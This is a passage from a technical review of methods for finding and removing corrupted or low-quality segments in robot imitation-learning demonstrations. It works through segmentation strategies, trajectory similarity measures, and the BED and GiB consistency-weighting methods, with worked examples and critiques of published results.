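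Chen and colleagues compared the visual decomposer with their keyframe rules on demonstrations of mixed quality. The visual method cut poor demonstrations into too many segments, some of them meaningless, while the keyframe rules gave complete and accurate segments for both good and poor demonstrations. They judged the segments by eye and illustrate the results with a task where a robot moves a can to a target area, which suits gripper rules. A gripper signal may not separate the stages of folding cloth as well, and this is one of the tasks on which Zhang, Li and colleagues show their method. The comparison is good evidence that visual boundaries can fail on bad data, but weaker evidence that keyframes are better in general.

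### Learned boundaries

Several recent projects use a vision-language model to divide robot videos into subtasks. *From Foundation to Application* (2026) treats grasping, carrying and releasing an object as one subtask. Its model adds a boundary only when the object or type of action changes, or when a long pause marks a new goal. *MachEmbodied-U0* (2026) starts with candidate boundaries from changes in action and state, adds evenly spaced ones, and then uses the images to adjust the boundaries. Annotations that fail a consistency check get one automatic revision before going to a person.

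These pipelines are mainly for attaching instructions to recordings, and segments that suit this purpose may not suit error removal. *Innata-0* (2026) starts a new interval when the goal changes. A failed grasp and the successful retry have the same goal, so they can fall in one segment, although the annotations link the failed attempt to its correction and record their outcomes separately. *RoboAtom* (2026) has explicit rules for this case. It splits a failed pick into a pick, a place and a second pick only if the images clearly show the gripper opening, the object left on a surface, the gripper empty and a distinct new grasp later. A brief slip that the operator corrects in the air therefore stays inside a longer segment.

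*Cortex* (2026) requires the names of the subtasks in order, but not hand-marked boundaries. Its algorithm finds the best set of boundaries for that order. Because the sequence only moves forward, it cannot represent a person going back to an earlier subtask, a limitation it shares with fixed scripts. Sojib and colleagues plan to try learned segmentation in place of their scripts, but a learned method will help with retries only if it allows stages to repeat.

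### Sliding windows

A sliding window avoids the need to choose boundaries beforehand. *SCIZOR* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) scores every two-second stretch of a recording by how far the task falls behind normal progress. A trained model estimates how many seconds of normal progress separate the first and last images. If the estimate is 0.5 seconds, the window is 1.5 seconds behind. The method divides this score equally among the steps in the window, then adds up each step's shares from all the windows that contain it.

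The overlap blurs the edges of a bad segment. In the 300-step example, with windows of 20 steps, every step from 111 to 189 shares at least one window with a corrupted step. Rejecting them all would leave 221 steps, fewer than with ten equal parts. A suitable threshold can save many of them, since steps near the ends of that range share fewer windows with corrupted ones. Zhang, Xie and colleagues also add a discounted sum of earlier scores to each step, so a mistake affects the scores of later steps and may penalise the recovery. The formula doesn't carry this effect backwards, although their discussion of the results says it does. The method also assumes steady progress, so it can treat stirring food or waiting for it to cook as an error.

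Yu and colleagues judge pieces of a demonstration that are shorter than the window their model sees. Each window has 32 frames spread over 46.5 seconds, most of a typical T-shirt demonstration. The model estimates progress between neighbouring frames, and they average the estimates for each frame over all the windows that cover it. This score ranked mistaken frames below productive ones 83% of the time, compared with 61% for the robot's speed. The sample contained only 24 mistakes, and the test does not show whether the score gives useful recoveries low scores too.

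### Single steps

Judging each step separately would save the most data in principle. *SynIL* (2026) argues for scoring each state-action pair or transition instead of whole demonstrations. But an action that is wrong at one stage of a task can be normal in a similar state at another, and a single pair doesn't show which stage it belongs to. Chen and colleagues criticise filtering by single pairs for this loss of context.

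With action chunking, corrupted actions also appear in training examples that start before the corrupted segment. If steps 130 to 170 are corrupted and each example contains 16 consecutive actions, the examples that start at steps 115 to 129 all include at least one corrupted action. Removing only the examples that start within the segment would leave those 15 in the training set.

### How long a segment should be

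Short segments save more data, but they give a test less evidence. A simple model shows how the two effects combine. Suppose a test gives each step a noisy score and averages the scores over the segment. Corrupted steps score μ higher than sound ones on average, and the noise has standard deviation σ and is independent from step to step. For a segment of n steps with k corrupted, the average rises by kμ/n and its noise is σ/√n, so the strength of the signal relative to the noise is

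z = (μ/σ) × k/√n

If μ/σ = 0.5, z is 1.2 for the whole 300-step demonstration and about 0.8 for each half. It rises to 2.1 for the middle third and 2.6 for the bad fifth, then falls to about 1.9 for each bad tenth and 0.5 for a single corrupted step. A segment that exactly matched the 41 corrupted steps would reach 3.2. With normally distributed noise and a threshold that wrongly rejects 5% of sound segments, the test would catch that segment 94% of the time, but a single corrupted step only 13% of the time. In real recordings, neighbouring scores tend to be correlated, so averaging helps less than these figures suggest.

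In Dasgupta's results, the classifier was right for 75% of whole demonstrations, 69% of halves and 71% of thirds. The parts did slightly better than the whole on the F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, so these figures don't settle whether division makes classification harder. False rejections are a clearer sign that it does. When 30% of demonstrations were altered and the classifier ran without the reward check that overrides some rejections, it rejected 50% of usable data with two parts and between 50% and 90% with three. Dasgupta attributes this to the spacecraft's varied starting positions, which make the early parts of unaltered demonstrations differ more from one another.

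Long segments have the opposite fault, since they can mix correct and altered actions. Dasgupta altered 60% of the recording, at the end, in six or nine out of ten demonstrations, and the classifier still accepted the first half. If the altered stretch covered the last 60%, a fifth of that half was wrong. The policy still landed, so the wrong actions did no visible harm, but the same share could matter more in a critical part of another task.

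Selecting by segment can keep a good deal more data than selecting whole demonstrations. Chen and colleagues kept 84.5% of their data when they selected by segment and 70.9% when they averaged the segment verdicts and selected whole demonstrations. But the best unit depends on how the errors are spread. Zhang, Xie and colleagues compared their step-level method with DemInf, which scores whole demonstrations. DemInf was at least as good on a dataset whose operators fell into three skill levels, where a bad demonstration tends to be bad throughout. On robot data that mixed a policy's actions with human corrections, the step-level method's success rate was 19.2 percentage points higher. Most of that gain came from also removing near-duplicate data, since filtering out bad steps alone gave 64.2% success, compared with 79.6% for the full method.

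A method that scores individual steps can also benefit from using information from the whole demonstration. In Zhang, Xie and colleagues' method, the demonstration's average score makes up half of each step's final score. Without that half, success rates fell by 1 to 9 points across the four tasks they tested, though the largest drop was on a task where results varied by about 8 points between training runs.

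## Testing segments against trusted demonstrations

The most direct way to test a segment is to compare it with the same stage of a trusted demonstration, one that a person has checked and found correct. Dasgupta measures their similarity in two ways, and a classifier uses both measurements to accept or reject the segment. This assumes that the trusted demonstrations resemble one another. If there are two good ways to do a task and the trusted set shows only one, the other will look corrupted. Dasgupta suggests clustering the trusted demonstrations for such tasks, but did not try it.

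### Occupancy measure

The occupancy measure scores how far a demonstration's states and actions overlap with those of the clean policy, which is a policy cloned from the trusted demonstrations. For a demonstration τ it is

OC(τ) = Σ π_c(a | s) × Σₜ κᵗ P(sₜ = s)

The outer sum runs over the state-action pairs (s, a) in τ, and the inner sum over time steps t. π_c(a | s) is the probability that the clean policy takes action a in state s, and P(sₜ = s) is the probability that it is in state s at step t. The discount κ, between 0 and 1, gives less weight to states that the policy reaches late. A pair scores highly if the clean policy often visits that state and usually takes that action there. The total is 0 if the clean policy never produces any of the pairs in τ.

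The formula above sums over the pairs of the demonstration under test, as Dasgupta's text describes. Dasgupta's printed formula instead runs the outer sum over the pairs of the trusted path, which would give all demonstrations of the same length the same score.

A LunarLander state consists of eight numbers, and two recordings almost never contain exactly the same state, so the measure also needs a rule for when two states count as equal, such as rounding. Dasgupta does not give one. Coarse rounding would hide small errors, but with fine rounding even good demonstrations would hardly overlap.

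### Fréchet distance

The Fréchet distance is the largest gap between two paths under the best ordered matching of their points. Suppose a person walks along one path and a dog along the other, each from start to finish. Both can stop or change speed, but neither can turn back. The Fréchet distance is the shortest leash that lets them both finish. In symbols,

FD(τ, τ_c) = min over a, b of [ max over t of ‖τ(a(t)) − τ_c(b(t))‖ ]

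where τ_c is the trusted path, t runs from 0 to 1, and a(t) and b(t) are the positions of the person and the dog along their paths. Identical paths have a distance of 0.

### Both measures on a toy path

Suppose a robot has to move along a row of five squares, numbered 0 to 4, and the clean policy always starts at square 0 and moves right. With κ = 1, each of the four state-action pairs on this trusted path contributes 1 × 1, so the path has an occupancy of 4. The table compares this path with six other recordings.

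| Recording | Occupancy | Fréchet distance |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted path | 4 | 0 |
| Same moves, 0.1 squares to one side | 0 | 0.1 |
| Edited record: action at square 2 reads "left", path unchanged | 3 | 0 |
| Re-executed error: sidestep at square 2, then right along the next row | 2 | 1 |
| One step back from square 2 to square 1, then on to the end | 5 | 0.5 |
| Ten-step wait at square 2, then on to the end | 4 | 0 |
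| Stop at square 2 for good | 2 | 2 |

The path 0.1 squares to one side is a good demonstration, but it shares no states with the trusted path, so its occupancy is 0. Dasgupta added the Fréchet distance to handle this case. The Fréchet distance compares only states, so it cannot detect the altered action. Only the occupancy measure can detect this kind of tampering, but one altered action barely changes it in a long recording. On a 250-step version of the same path, occupancy would fall from 250 to 249, whether the altered action was harmless or fatal.

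Stepping back raises the occupancy above that of the trusted path, since the robot makes the correct move from square 1 twice. Neither measure detects the wait. *Free-Energy-Gated Plasticity for Real-Time Online Motor Learning in Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) compares each segment of movement with the average of ten recorded demonstrations using dynamic time warping, an ordered matching that adds up the gaps instead of taking the largest. It also tests duration separately, because time warping misses segments that follow the right path but take an implausible time. The duration test can't replace time warping, since a wrong path can take a plausible time.

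Taking the largest gap can reveal a failure that adding up the gaps misses. *Imitation Learning from a Single Temporally Misaligned Video* (2025) constructs a case where time warping gives the same score to a path that completes every stage and a path that gets stuck at the second. The Fréchet distance would separate them, as it does in the last row of the table. But a single bad sensor reading can determine the Fréchet distance for the whole segment.

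Both measures can also give misleading results on segments. The Fréchet distance matches the two ends of a segment to the two ends of the trusted one. On the toy path, if an early pause leaves the first half ending at square 1 instead of square 2, the distance is 1 even though no move was wrong. *COLLAGE* (2025) uses a form of time warping that can match a short segment to any stretch of a longer demonstration. It uses this to find old recordings that could help with a new task, but the same matching would suit a corruption test. The occupancy measure is a sum, so half of the trusted path scores 2 instead of 4. A classifier that learned its thresholds from whole recordings could mistake a shorter segment for a less similar one.

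### Labels, training data and voting

Dasgupta trained the classifier on 400 demonstrations with nearly 100,000 state-action pairs in total, or about 250 steps each. Some were clean, and the rest came from the same four attacks and the same levels of η and γ as the LunarLander experiments. The correct verdict for each one depends on its return:

accept if R(τ) ≥ (1 − ε) R_max, otherwise reject

Here R_max is the maximum return and ε is a tolerance whose value Dasgupta does not give. The label therefore reflects how well the demonstration scored, not whether anyone altered it. A demonstration with a few altered steps counts as acceptable if it still lands well, while an unaltered but clumsy one may not.

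This rule suits re-executed demonstrations better than edited ones. The states in an edited record still show the original landing, with its 320 points, so only the fuel costs change, by at most 0.3 points per step. Altering 75 steps would change a return of about 270 by at most 22.5, so many edited records could keep the label "accept". According to a footnote in Dasgupta's paper, the expert usually supplies only the actions, and a model of the environment generates the states. This suggests that Dasgupta re-executed the altered demonstrations, even though the pseudocode changes only the labels.

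The classifier combines four standard methods by simple majority vote: a nearest-neighbour classifier that uses two neighbours, a support vector machine with a polynomial kernel, a decision tree up to nine levels deep, and AdaBoost, which combines 50 simple classifiers. Dasgupta gives no rule for breaking a two-two tie.

The committee learned to reject demonstrations with an occupancy near 0 or a Fréchet distance above about 1.5, with a curved boundary in between. The distance depends on the units of the state variables. In LunarLander, contact is recorded as 0 or 1 for each leg. Unless the variables are rescaled, a segment that ends with both legs on the ground is therefore at least √2 (about 1.4) away from one that ends in the air, which is already close to the threshold.

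Training this detector requires both a trusted set and altered examples with known returns. The training attacks were the same as those in the later experiments, so the results don't show how well the detector would do against an unfamiliar attack.

### Accuracy and F1

Dasgupta then tested the classifier on 1,000 recordings, which were whole demonstrations, halves or thirds. The F1 score concentrates on one of the two classes. If c is the share of all test cases that belong to this class and get the correct verdict, and e is the share of wrong verdicts, then

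F1 = 2c / (2c + e)

Since e is 1 minus the accuracy, the two published figures are enough to calculate c. The rest of the accuracy comes from correct verdicts on the other class.

| Test recordings | Accuracy | F1 | Correct, class that F1 counts | Correct, other class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole demonstrations | 0.75 | 0.78 | 44% | 31% |
| Halves | 0.69 | 0.82 | 69% | about 0% |
| Thirds | 0.71 | 0.81 | 62% | 9% |

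For halves, almost all the correct verdicts fall in one class. Correct verdicts in the other class make up at most 1.3% of the test cases, allowing for rounding. A classifier that gave every half the same label would produce these figures if that label were correct for 69% of them. Its accuracy would be 0.69 and its F1 would be 1.38/1.69, or 0.82.

This is only a caution, because Dasgupta doesn't report how many test cases belonged to each class, and the calculation fails if the published F1 is an average over both classes. The classifier also distinguished between halves in some later experiments, accepting the first half and rejecting the second when the attack came at the end of the demonstration. Still, the higher F1 for halves isn't evidence that the detector works better on them than on whole demonstrations.

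Dasgupta adds that false accepts stayed below 10% for all three lengths. A detector that rejected everything would have no false accepts, so this figure means little without the rate of false rejects.

### The return override

A segment that the classifier rejects gets a second chance. If its return is R_demo and the trusted segment's return is R_trusted, the algorithm readmits it when

R_demo / R_trusted > 1 − ε

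The aim is to save demonstrations that do the task well in an unfamiliar way, which both measures would score as different. The override can only restore segments that the classifier has rejected, so it can't remove a corrupted segment that the classifier has accepted.

When 30% of demonstrations were altered, the override determined most of the verdicts. Dasgupta lists nine such datasets in which demonstrations were divided into halves. The override reversed the classifier's verdict on the first half in all nine, and on the second half in two. At the higher levels of η, removing the override changed none of the verdicts.

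These results give a single verdict for all the first halves of a dataset's demonstrations and another for all the second halves, rather than a verdict for each demonstration. If 300 of 1,000 demonstrations were altered in their second half, accepting the second halves keeps 300 bad segments, and rejecting them discards 700 good ones. In all nine datasets, the policy's reward is the same to two decimal places before and after the procedure, so the procedure seems to have removed nothing, not even the altered segments.

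The override also needs a reward function, which many people use imitation learning to avoid. Even with a reward function, the ratio can rank segments in the wrong order when returns are negative. If the trusted segment has a return of −10, a much worse segment with a return of −50 has a ratio of 5 and passes, while a better one with a return of −5 has a ratio of 0.5 and fails. In the game as Dasgupta describes it, the first half of a landing earns only fuel penalties, so its return would normally be negative. If the experiments kept the standard game's extra points for approaching the pad, some first halves would have positive returns and the problem would arise less often.

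The labelling rule has the same flaw if it applies to segments. With R_max = −10 and ε = 0.1, a segment needs a return of at least −9, so even the best segment, with a return of −10, fails. Requiring R_demo to be within a fixed margin of R_trusted would avoid both errors.

The override could also readmit wrong labels when a record's actions have been edited, because the return calculated from that record stays close to the trusted one. To find the true return, someone would have to replay the altered actions in the game.

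### Theorem 1

Dasgupta also tries to prove that a worse policy must produce divergent demonstrations. Dasgupta calls a policy π dominated by a policy π′ if the value (expected return) of π is less than 1 − ε times the value of π′. Two demonstrations are divergent if the distance D between them exceeds a threshold δ. According to Theorem 1, if π′ dominates π, then a demonstration from π diverges from a demonstration from π′.

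The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the demonstrations are not divergent, and set δ = 0. Then D is 0 and both demonstrations pass through the same states. But the two policies have different values, so their rewards must differ at some step. At that step, either the states differ, or the states are the same and the actions differ, which leads to different next states. Both cases contradict the assumption that all the states are the same.

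Setting δ = 0 removes the hard part of the problem, although Dasgupta presents it as losing no generality. No two landings are identical, so a practical detector needs a threshold above 0, and a bad demonstration can stay below that threshold. For example, a gripper that closes 5 millimetres to one side of a handle may miss it, even though its whole path lies within a centimetre of the correct one.

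The last step of the proof fails if two actions have the same effect on the state. Pushing against a wall and doing nothing both leave a robot where it is, but pushing uses more energy and so may earn a lower reward. A policy can also have a lower value even though most of its demonstrations don't diverge at all, for example if it copies the better policy perfectly in 80% of episodes and crashes in the other 20%.

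The proof supports only the claim that, in a deterministic task where every action has a distinct effect, a worse policy can't exactly retrace a better policy's path from the same start. This claim does not cover edited records.

Dasgupta acknowledges that the converse of the theorem is false, since a divergent demonstration may be better than the trusted one, and gives this as the reason for the override. A further lemma extends the argument to segments. If one policy has a lower total return than another, it must have a lower return in at least one segment, because the total is the sum of the segment returns. However, the error may have occurred in an earlier segment. A wrong turn in the first half of a landing may not lower the return until the spacecraft crashes in the second half.

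### Learning a score from quality labels

Trusted demonstrations need not serve as a template. Kuhar, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Discern*, start with demonstrations that already carry a label of good, okay or bad, and train a network to score segments of new ones. The method, L2D, works in four steps:

1. An encoder network turns each segment into a short list of numbers. Training pulls together segments from demonstrations with the same label and pushes apart those with different labels. The first and last stretches of a task look much alike whatever the quality, so the encoder also learns to group these by their place in the task.
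2. A second network, the quality critic, sees pairs of segments from demonstrations with different labels, and learns to give the higher score to the one with the better label.
3. A statistical model of the scores typical of each label sorts the segments of a new demonstration into good, okay and bad.
4. The system ranks demonstrations by their share of good segments and keeps the highest.

Every state also includes its position in the recording, from 0 at the start to 1 at the end, so that the scores can reflect the stage of the task. Kuhar and colleagues found that adding position raised the total distance between the scores of good, okay and bad demonstrations from 0.96 to 1.77. The distance was 0.42 with the critic alone and 1.87 with every component.

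The main test used 300 demonstrations of the Square task from six operators. The system was trained on 150 of them and then chose 50 from the other 150, which included 50 good ones. It chose 43 good demonstrations when the same operators had supplied both sets, and 39 when the operators were new, compared with 18 for random selection. The table shows how often the resulting policies succeeded.

| Operators | Random selection | L2D | Perfect selection |
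|---|---|---|---|
| Same as in training | 44% | 66% | 66% |
| New | 20% | 44% | 46% |

The two rows are not directly comparable because the policies in the first row also trained on the 50 best labelled demonstrations. In both cases, the system came close to perfect selection. On a real cube-stacking robot, 97% of the demonstrations it selected were of high quality, compared with 33% for random selection, and success rose from five to eight out of ten trials per policy. On a lifting task, only 45% of the demonstrations it selected were of high quality.

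This evidence all concerns choosing whole demonstrations. Kuhar and colleagues score segments but keep or discard the entire recording, which they name as a limitation. They show that jittering and waving received low scores in two stacking demonstrations, but they did not measure how accurately the scores locate errors. The training labels make errors harder to locate because each segment takes the label of its whole demonstration, so a perfect grasp in a bad demonstration counts as a bad example.

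Quality labels also take time to collect. *Imitating the Imperfect* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) replaces most of them with a record of who supplied each demonstration. The method uses differences between demonstrators to separate better actions from worse ones, and needs only a few answers from an expert to identify the better group.

Trusted data can also be used to test a policy after training. DataMIL, a baseline in *RoboDrop* (2026), estimates how useful each piece of data is from its effect on a policy's loss on held-out clean demonstrations. A segment can therefore score well without resembling any trusted segment. But the loss covers only the states in the clean demonstrations, so a segment that shows a recovery from an unusual state may receive a low score.

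### Actions that lead back to trusted states

*How to Leverage Diverse Demonstrations in Offline Imitation Learning* (Yue, Liu and colleagues, 2024) focuses on recoveries, the actions that correct a mistake. A small trusted set covers few states, so a similarity test rejects correct actions in unfamiliar states, including recoveries. Yue and colleagues instead judge an action by whether it leads back to a state in the trusted demonstrations.

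They first train a classifier, called a discriminator, to tell trusted states from the states in the whole dataset. Its ideal output for a state s is

d(s) = p_e(s) / (p_e(s) + p_u(s))

where p_e(s) is how common the state is in the trusted demonstrations and p_u(s) is how common it is in all the data. Yue and colleagues treat a state as trusted if d(s) is above 0.2, which means that it is at least a quarter as common in the trusted demonstrations as in the data overall. Whenever an imperfect demonstration reaches such a state, the method selects the 20 state-action pairs before it. The policy then learns the trusted actions in trusted states, and the selected actions only in other states.

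Suppose an operator drops a nut at step 100, fumbles for a few steps, picks it up and returns to a trusted state at step 109. The method selects steps 89 to 108. The action that dropped the nut took place in a trusted state, so it has almost no influence on training. The fumbling and recovery took place in unfamiliar states, so the policy learns both. The method therefore keeps the recovery, which a similarity test would discard, but doesn't cleanly separate it from the mistake.

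The method also relies on the recorded action having actually produced the recorded next state. If a record has been edited to show a wrong action, that action still appears to lead where the original one led. If this happens in an unfamiliar state shortly before a trusted one, the method would select the wrong label.

Yue and colleagues support the approach with a bound for deterministic tasks with a finite number of states |S| and episodes of H steps. It assumes n_e trusted demonstrations and n_s extra recorded steps that each lead from a starting state to the start of a trusted demonstration. The expected return then falls short of the expert's by at most

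|S|H / (e(n_e + n_s)) + (Δ + 1) √(|S| / (e n_e))

where e is about 2.718 and Δ is the largest difference in the expert's return between starting states. Only the first term grows with the length of the episode, and extra recovery steps shrink it. For simple cloning, the corresponding gap grows in proportion to |S|H/n_e, which only more trusted demonstrations can reduce.

The method scored highest on 20 of 21 simulated tasks, each with 1,000 imperfect demonstrations and between 1 and 25 trusted ones. On a task with a four-legged walking robot, it scored 62.7 and the next best method scored 35.9, on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 100 is an expert. On an image-based running task, selecting only the step before each trusted state gave a score of 25, compared with 42 for selecting the 20 steps before it. Selecting more than 20 steps brought no improvement.

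A later retest was less favourable. *Robust Offline Imitation Learning Through State-level Trajectory Stitching* (Wang, Mei and colleagues, 2025) gave the method more trusted data, with 5 demonstrations for most walking and navigation tasks and 50 for tasks with a robotic hand. The method did worse than cloning the trusted demonstrations alone on 4 of 11 tasks. Three of those differences are uncertain because scores varied widely between runs, by about 33 points on one task. The difference is clearer on the fourth, a two-legged walking task where the method scored 85.5 and cloning scored 99.1. One possible reason is that imperfect data adds less when there are enough trusted demonstrations to clone.

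Wang and colleagues' own method also looks for actions that lead back to trusted states, but replaces the discriminator with a distance between states. They measure this distance in a representation learned by a network that predicts how states change. The method beat cloning the trusted data alone on all 11 tasks, though only narrowly on two. They also plotted the similarity to trusted states during a failed attempt to pour tea. It was high while the robot grasped the teapot and fell when the robot failed to position it over the cup. A segment test needs this kind of signal, but the plot only illustrates the signal and does not measure its accuracy.

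Neither group planted errors in otherwise correct demonstrations. The imperfect data came mainly from random or weak policies, failed attempts and recordings of other goals. The experiments therefore show that poor data can contain useful actions, but not how precisely either method would isolate a short corrupted segment. Both methods also need the imperfect demonstrations to reach some of the same states as the trusted ones. Yue and colleagues note that in some tasks only an expert may be able to reach those states, in which case none of the suspect actions would lead to them.

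## Finding corrupted segments without trusted demonstrations

When nobody has checked any of the demonstrations, a detector has to infer what a correct performance looks like from the suspect data. *Self Supervised Detection of Incorrect Human Demonstrations* (Sojib and Begum, 2024) assumes that correct demonstrations outnumber incorrect ones and resemble one another more than incorrect ones do. The largest group of similar demonstrations should then be the correct one.

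### When the majority is wrong

The second assumption can make up for a failure of the first, as when R-MaxEnt picked out two correct demonstrations from a set that also contained three random ones. But if most demonstrations share one mistake, perhaps because the same person taught all the operators a bad grasp, the detector removes the correct demonstrations and the policy trains only on those that contain the mistake.

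A correct but unusual method can also look like an error. In the tea-making study, Hussein and Begum let participants choose the order of the steps. Most added the tea bag before the sugar and milk, and a few added it afterwards. Hussein and Begum call the less common order suboptimal, and their detector flagged every video that used it, whether the set contained one such video or eight alongside ten of the common kind. A user who considered both orders correct would have lost up to 44% of the data. The weights partly separated the unusual videos from incorrect ones. In a set that also contained two incorrect videos, the weights fell into three groups, so a user who knew to expect three could have kept the middle one.

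The assumption changes when it is applied to segments instead of whole demonstrations. Suppose ten people each perform a three-stage task and each gets one stage wrong. None of the demonstrations is fully correct, but if the errors are spread evenly, each stage is correct in six or seven of the ten, so a method that compared people stage by stage could still find the errors. This comparison can fail when one stage is hard. If 60% of people fail the same stage and perform the other two well, only 20% of all segments are bad, but most attempts at the hard stage are wrong.

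### Weighting whole demonstrations by consistency

Sojib and Begum's method, BED (Behavior Cloning for Error Discovery), clones a policy from all the demonstrations and at the same time learns a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1 for each one. It minimises

L = Σᵢ wᵢ (c Aᵢ + h Gᵢ + q Pᵢ) + k (mN − Σᵢ wᵢ)²

The three terms in the first bracket measure how inconsistent demonstration i is with the rest:

- Aᵢ is the average squared difference between its actions and the ones the cloned policy predicts.
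- Gᵢ is the distance between its final state and the average final state.
- Pᵢ is the distance between its path and the average path.

BED measures the two distances on features the policy network learns, and it uses each demonstration's current weight when computing the averages. N is the number of demonstrations, m is the share the user expects to be correct, and c, h, q and k set the importance of each term.

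The first part of the loss is smallest when every weight is 0. The last term prevents this by penalising a total weight that differs from mN. Together they work like a threshold. If eᵢ is the whole first bracket for demonstration i, its weight rises as long as

eᵢ < 2k (mN − Σⱼ wⱼ)

and falls otherwise. Take ten demonstrations with m = 0.8 and k = 1, where eight have an inconsistency of 0.2 and two have an inconsistency of 3. The weights settle when their total is 7.9, because the right-hand side is then 0.2. The eight consistent demonstrations end up with weights of about 0.99 and the other two with 0, and BED rounds these to 1 and 0.

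In practice, the inconsistencies also change during training. As a demonstration loses weight, the policy and the average path follow the others more closely, which makes that demonstration look even more inconsistent. This feedback makes corrupted demonstrations easier to distinguish from good ones when the majority is right, but it further reduces the weight of good demonstrations when the majority is wrong.

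### What BED misses

Sojib and Begum collected demonstrations from 15 people with no robotics experience, who steered a simulated or real arm by tilting a phone. Some struggled with the controls but finished the task, and others failed. The researchers added deliberate failures, such as picking up a spoon efficiently and then throwing it on the table. They then mixed each kind of error with expert demonstrations so that 20% of each set was bad. The table shows how many bad demonstrations BED accepted.

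| Task | Struggled but finished | Failed | Deliberate failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift a cube | 1 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Move a can | 2 of 30 | 4 of 30 | 13 of 30 |
| Square | 3 of 20 | 7 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Close a drawer (real robot) | 2 of 14 | 2 of 14 | 3 of 14 |
| Pick up a spoon (real robot) | 0 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 7 of 20 |

BED most often missed deliberate failures on the can and spoon tasks. A skilled operator recorded the can failures, so they were smooth and efficient and looked correct for most of their length. Demonstrations in which the operator struggled throughout were easier to detect. This suggests that BED would have trouble detecting short corrupted segments, since a demonstration that is normal for 90% of its length contributes mostly normal steps to BED's averages.

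Removing the demonstrations that BED rejected still raised success rates considerably. In the sets with failed attempts, success rose from 71% to 90% on lifting, from 59% to 67% on the can task and from 23% to 52% on Square. On the real robot, it rose from 0% to 100% on the drawer task and from 20% to 100% on the spoon task. These rates are close to those of policies trained on entirely correct sets of the original size, which reached 99% on lifting, 69% on the can task, 57% on Square and 100% on both real-robot tasks.

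The user has to guess m, the share of correct demonstrations. With 150 demonstrations and m = 0.6, BED's target is to reject 60, so if only 15 are bad, at least 45 of those 60 are good. When m was too high, BED still rejected all the bad demonstrations in a test reported by Sojib and Begum. With m = 0.8, its target was to reject 30 of the 150, but 60 were bad and it accepted none of them. The threshold above explains how it could reject at least twice its target. If BED accepts only the 90 good demonstrations, the total is 30 short of its target of 120, but with k = 1, the value in the main detection test, any demonstration with an inconsistency above 60 is still rejected.

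Sojib and Begum also ran BED without a target. On sets with 15, 30, 45 and 60 bad demonstrations, it accepted 5, 0, 1 and 0 of them and rejected two or three good ones each time. This is very accurate, but without a target, the loss as printed is smallest when all the weights are 0. The weights of inconsistent demonstrations fall faster than those of consistent ones, so the result probably depends on stopping training before the weights of the good demonstrations fall too far.

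*RoboDrop* uses a fixed confidence threshold instead of a target number. It removes an episode when the estimated confidence that a non-expert supplied it reaches 0.8, whatever the share of non-expert data. On four real-robot tasks with 90 episodes each, it removed 17 to 21 episodes per task. On average, 94% of the removed episodes came from non-experts, and it removed 90% of all non-expert episodes. It too keeps or removes each episode whole.

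### From demonstrations to subtasks

GiB, the method that Sojib and colleagues describe in *Good in Bad*, starts with BED and then looks inside the demonstrations. BED supplies the weights and a network that turns each state, including the camera images, into a list of features z. Task-specific scripts cut every demonstration into subtasks. For each subtask, GiB collects the features of all the steps in demonstrations with weight 1 and calculates their mean μ and their covariance matrix Σ, which describes how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. These define a Gaussian, or bell-shaped, distribution of normal states. The Mahalanobis distance of a state from this distribution is

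d(z) = √[(z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)]

It measures distance in units of normal variation. Suppose two independent features both have mean 0, and the first has a standard deviation of 1 and the second 0.1. A state at (2, 0) has a distance of 2/1 = 2. A state at (0, 0.5) has a distance of 0.5/0.1 = 5, although its Euclidean distance from the mean is smaller. GiB therefore assigns a large distance to even small deviations in what all good demonstrations do the same way, such as the position of the gripper at the moment of the grasp, and tolerates larger deviations where good demonstrations differ.

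GiB averages the distance over all the steps of each subtask, ranks the subtasks from all demonstrations together, and removes the ρ subtasks with the highest averages. The ranking includes demonstrations that BED accepted, so GiB can remove one failed subtask from an otherwise good demonstration. It can also keep the good subtasks of a demonstration that BED rejected.

The average can hide a short error. If 90 steps of a 100-step subtask have a distance of 1 and the other 10 have a distance of 6, the average is 1.5. A correct subtask performed in a slightly unusual style, with a distance of 1.6 at every step, would rank as worse.

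GiB also scores only the states, so an edited record gets normal subtask scores. BED's action term might give the whole demonstration a low weight, but the final ranking couldn't locate the altered segment. GiB doesn't require all three stages to come from people who perform well, but it fits its model of each subtask only on demonstrations that BED accepted as a whole, so it can't fully exploit data in which each person gets a different stage wrong.

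Recoveries raise the distance too, because they are rare. In one coffee-making demonstration, the distance peaks as the robot nudges a fallen coffee pod upright, then declines over the next 200 steps. Sojib and colleagues suggest using this pattern to identify recoveries in future. For now, GiB keeps or removes a recovery along with the rest of its subtask.

### Small gains in simulation

The simulated data came from one expert, an author of the paper, and five people aged 31 to 61 without a technical or gaming background, who made their mistakes naturally. For each of two tasks, Square and making coffee, Sojib and colleagues combined 40 expert demonstrations with 30 from non-experts. They combined 40 with 20 for putting a mug in a drawer, and 30 with 20 for a seven-stage kitchen task. Expert demonstrations therefore made up between 57% and 67% of each set, which meets the majority assumption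 by design.

The researchers trained a diffusion policy on each version of the data. A diffusion policy generates actions by gradually removing noise from random values. The table shows average success over three training runs. "Known bad removed" means they discarded exactly the demonstrations they knew to be bad.

| Task | All data | Known bad removed | BED | GiB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.49 |
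| Mug | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Coffee | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| Kitchen | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Mean | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.73 |

DemInf, the method that scores whole demonstrations, averaged 0.69, and a general-purpose outlier detector called LOF averaged 0.68.

In these tests, working with subtasks put GiB 0.02 ahead of BED, which is less than the average variation between training runs (0.03 for GiB and 0.06 for BED). The whole lead comes from the Square and coffee tasks. On the mug task, BED found exactly the bad demonstrations, and adding back their sound subtasks made no difference. GiB's gain of 0.08 over training on all the demonstrations is more convincing, but BED alone achieves most of it.

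The kitchen results are hard to interpret. Discarding exactly the bad demonstrations gave 0.77, slightly less than keeping every demonstration. Sojib and colleagues take this as a sign that removing whole demonstrations wastes useful data on long tasks. But BED also removes whole demonstrations, and it matched GiB at 0.87, with a spread of 0.15 between runs.

### The real-robot puzzle

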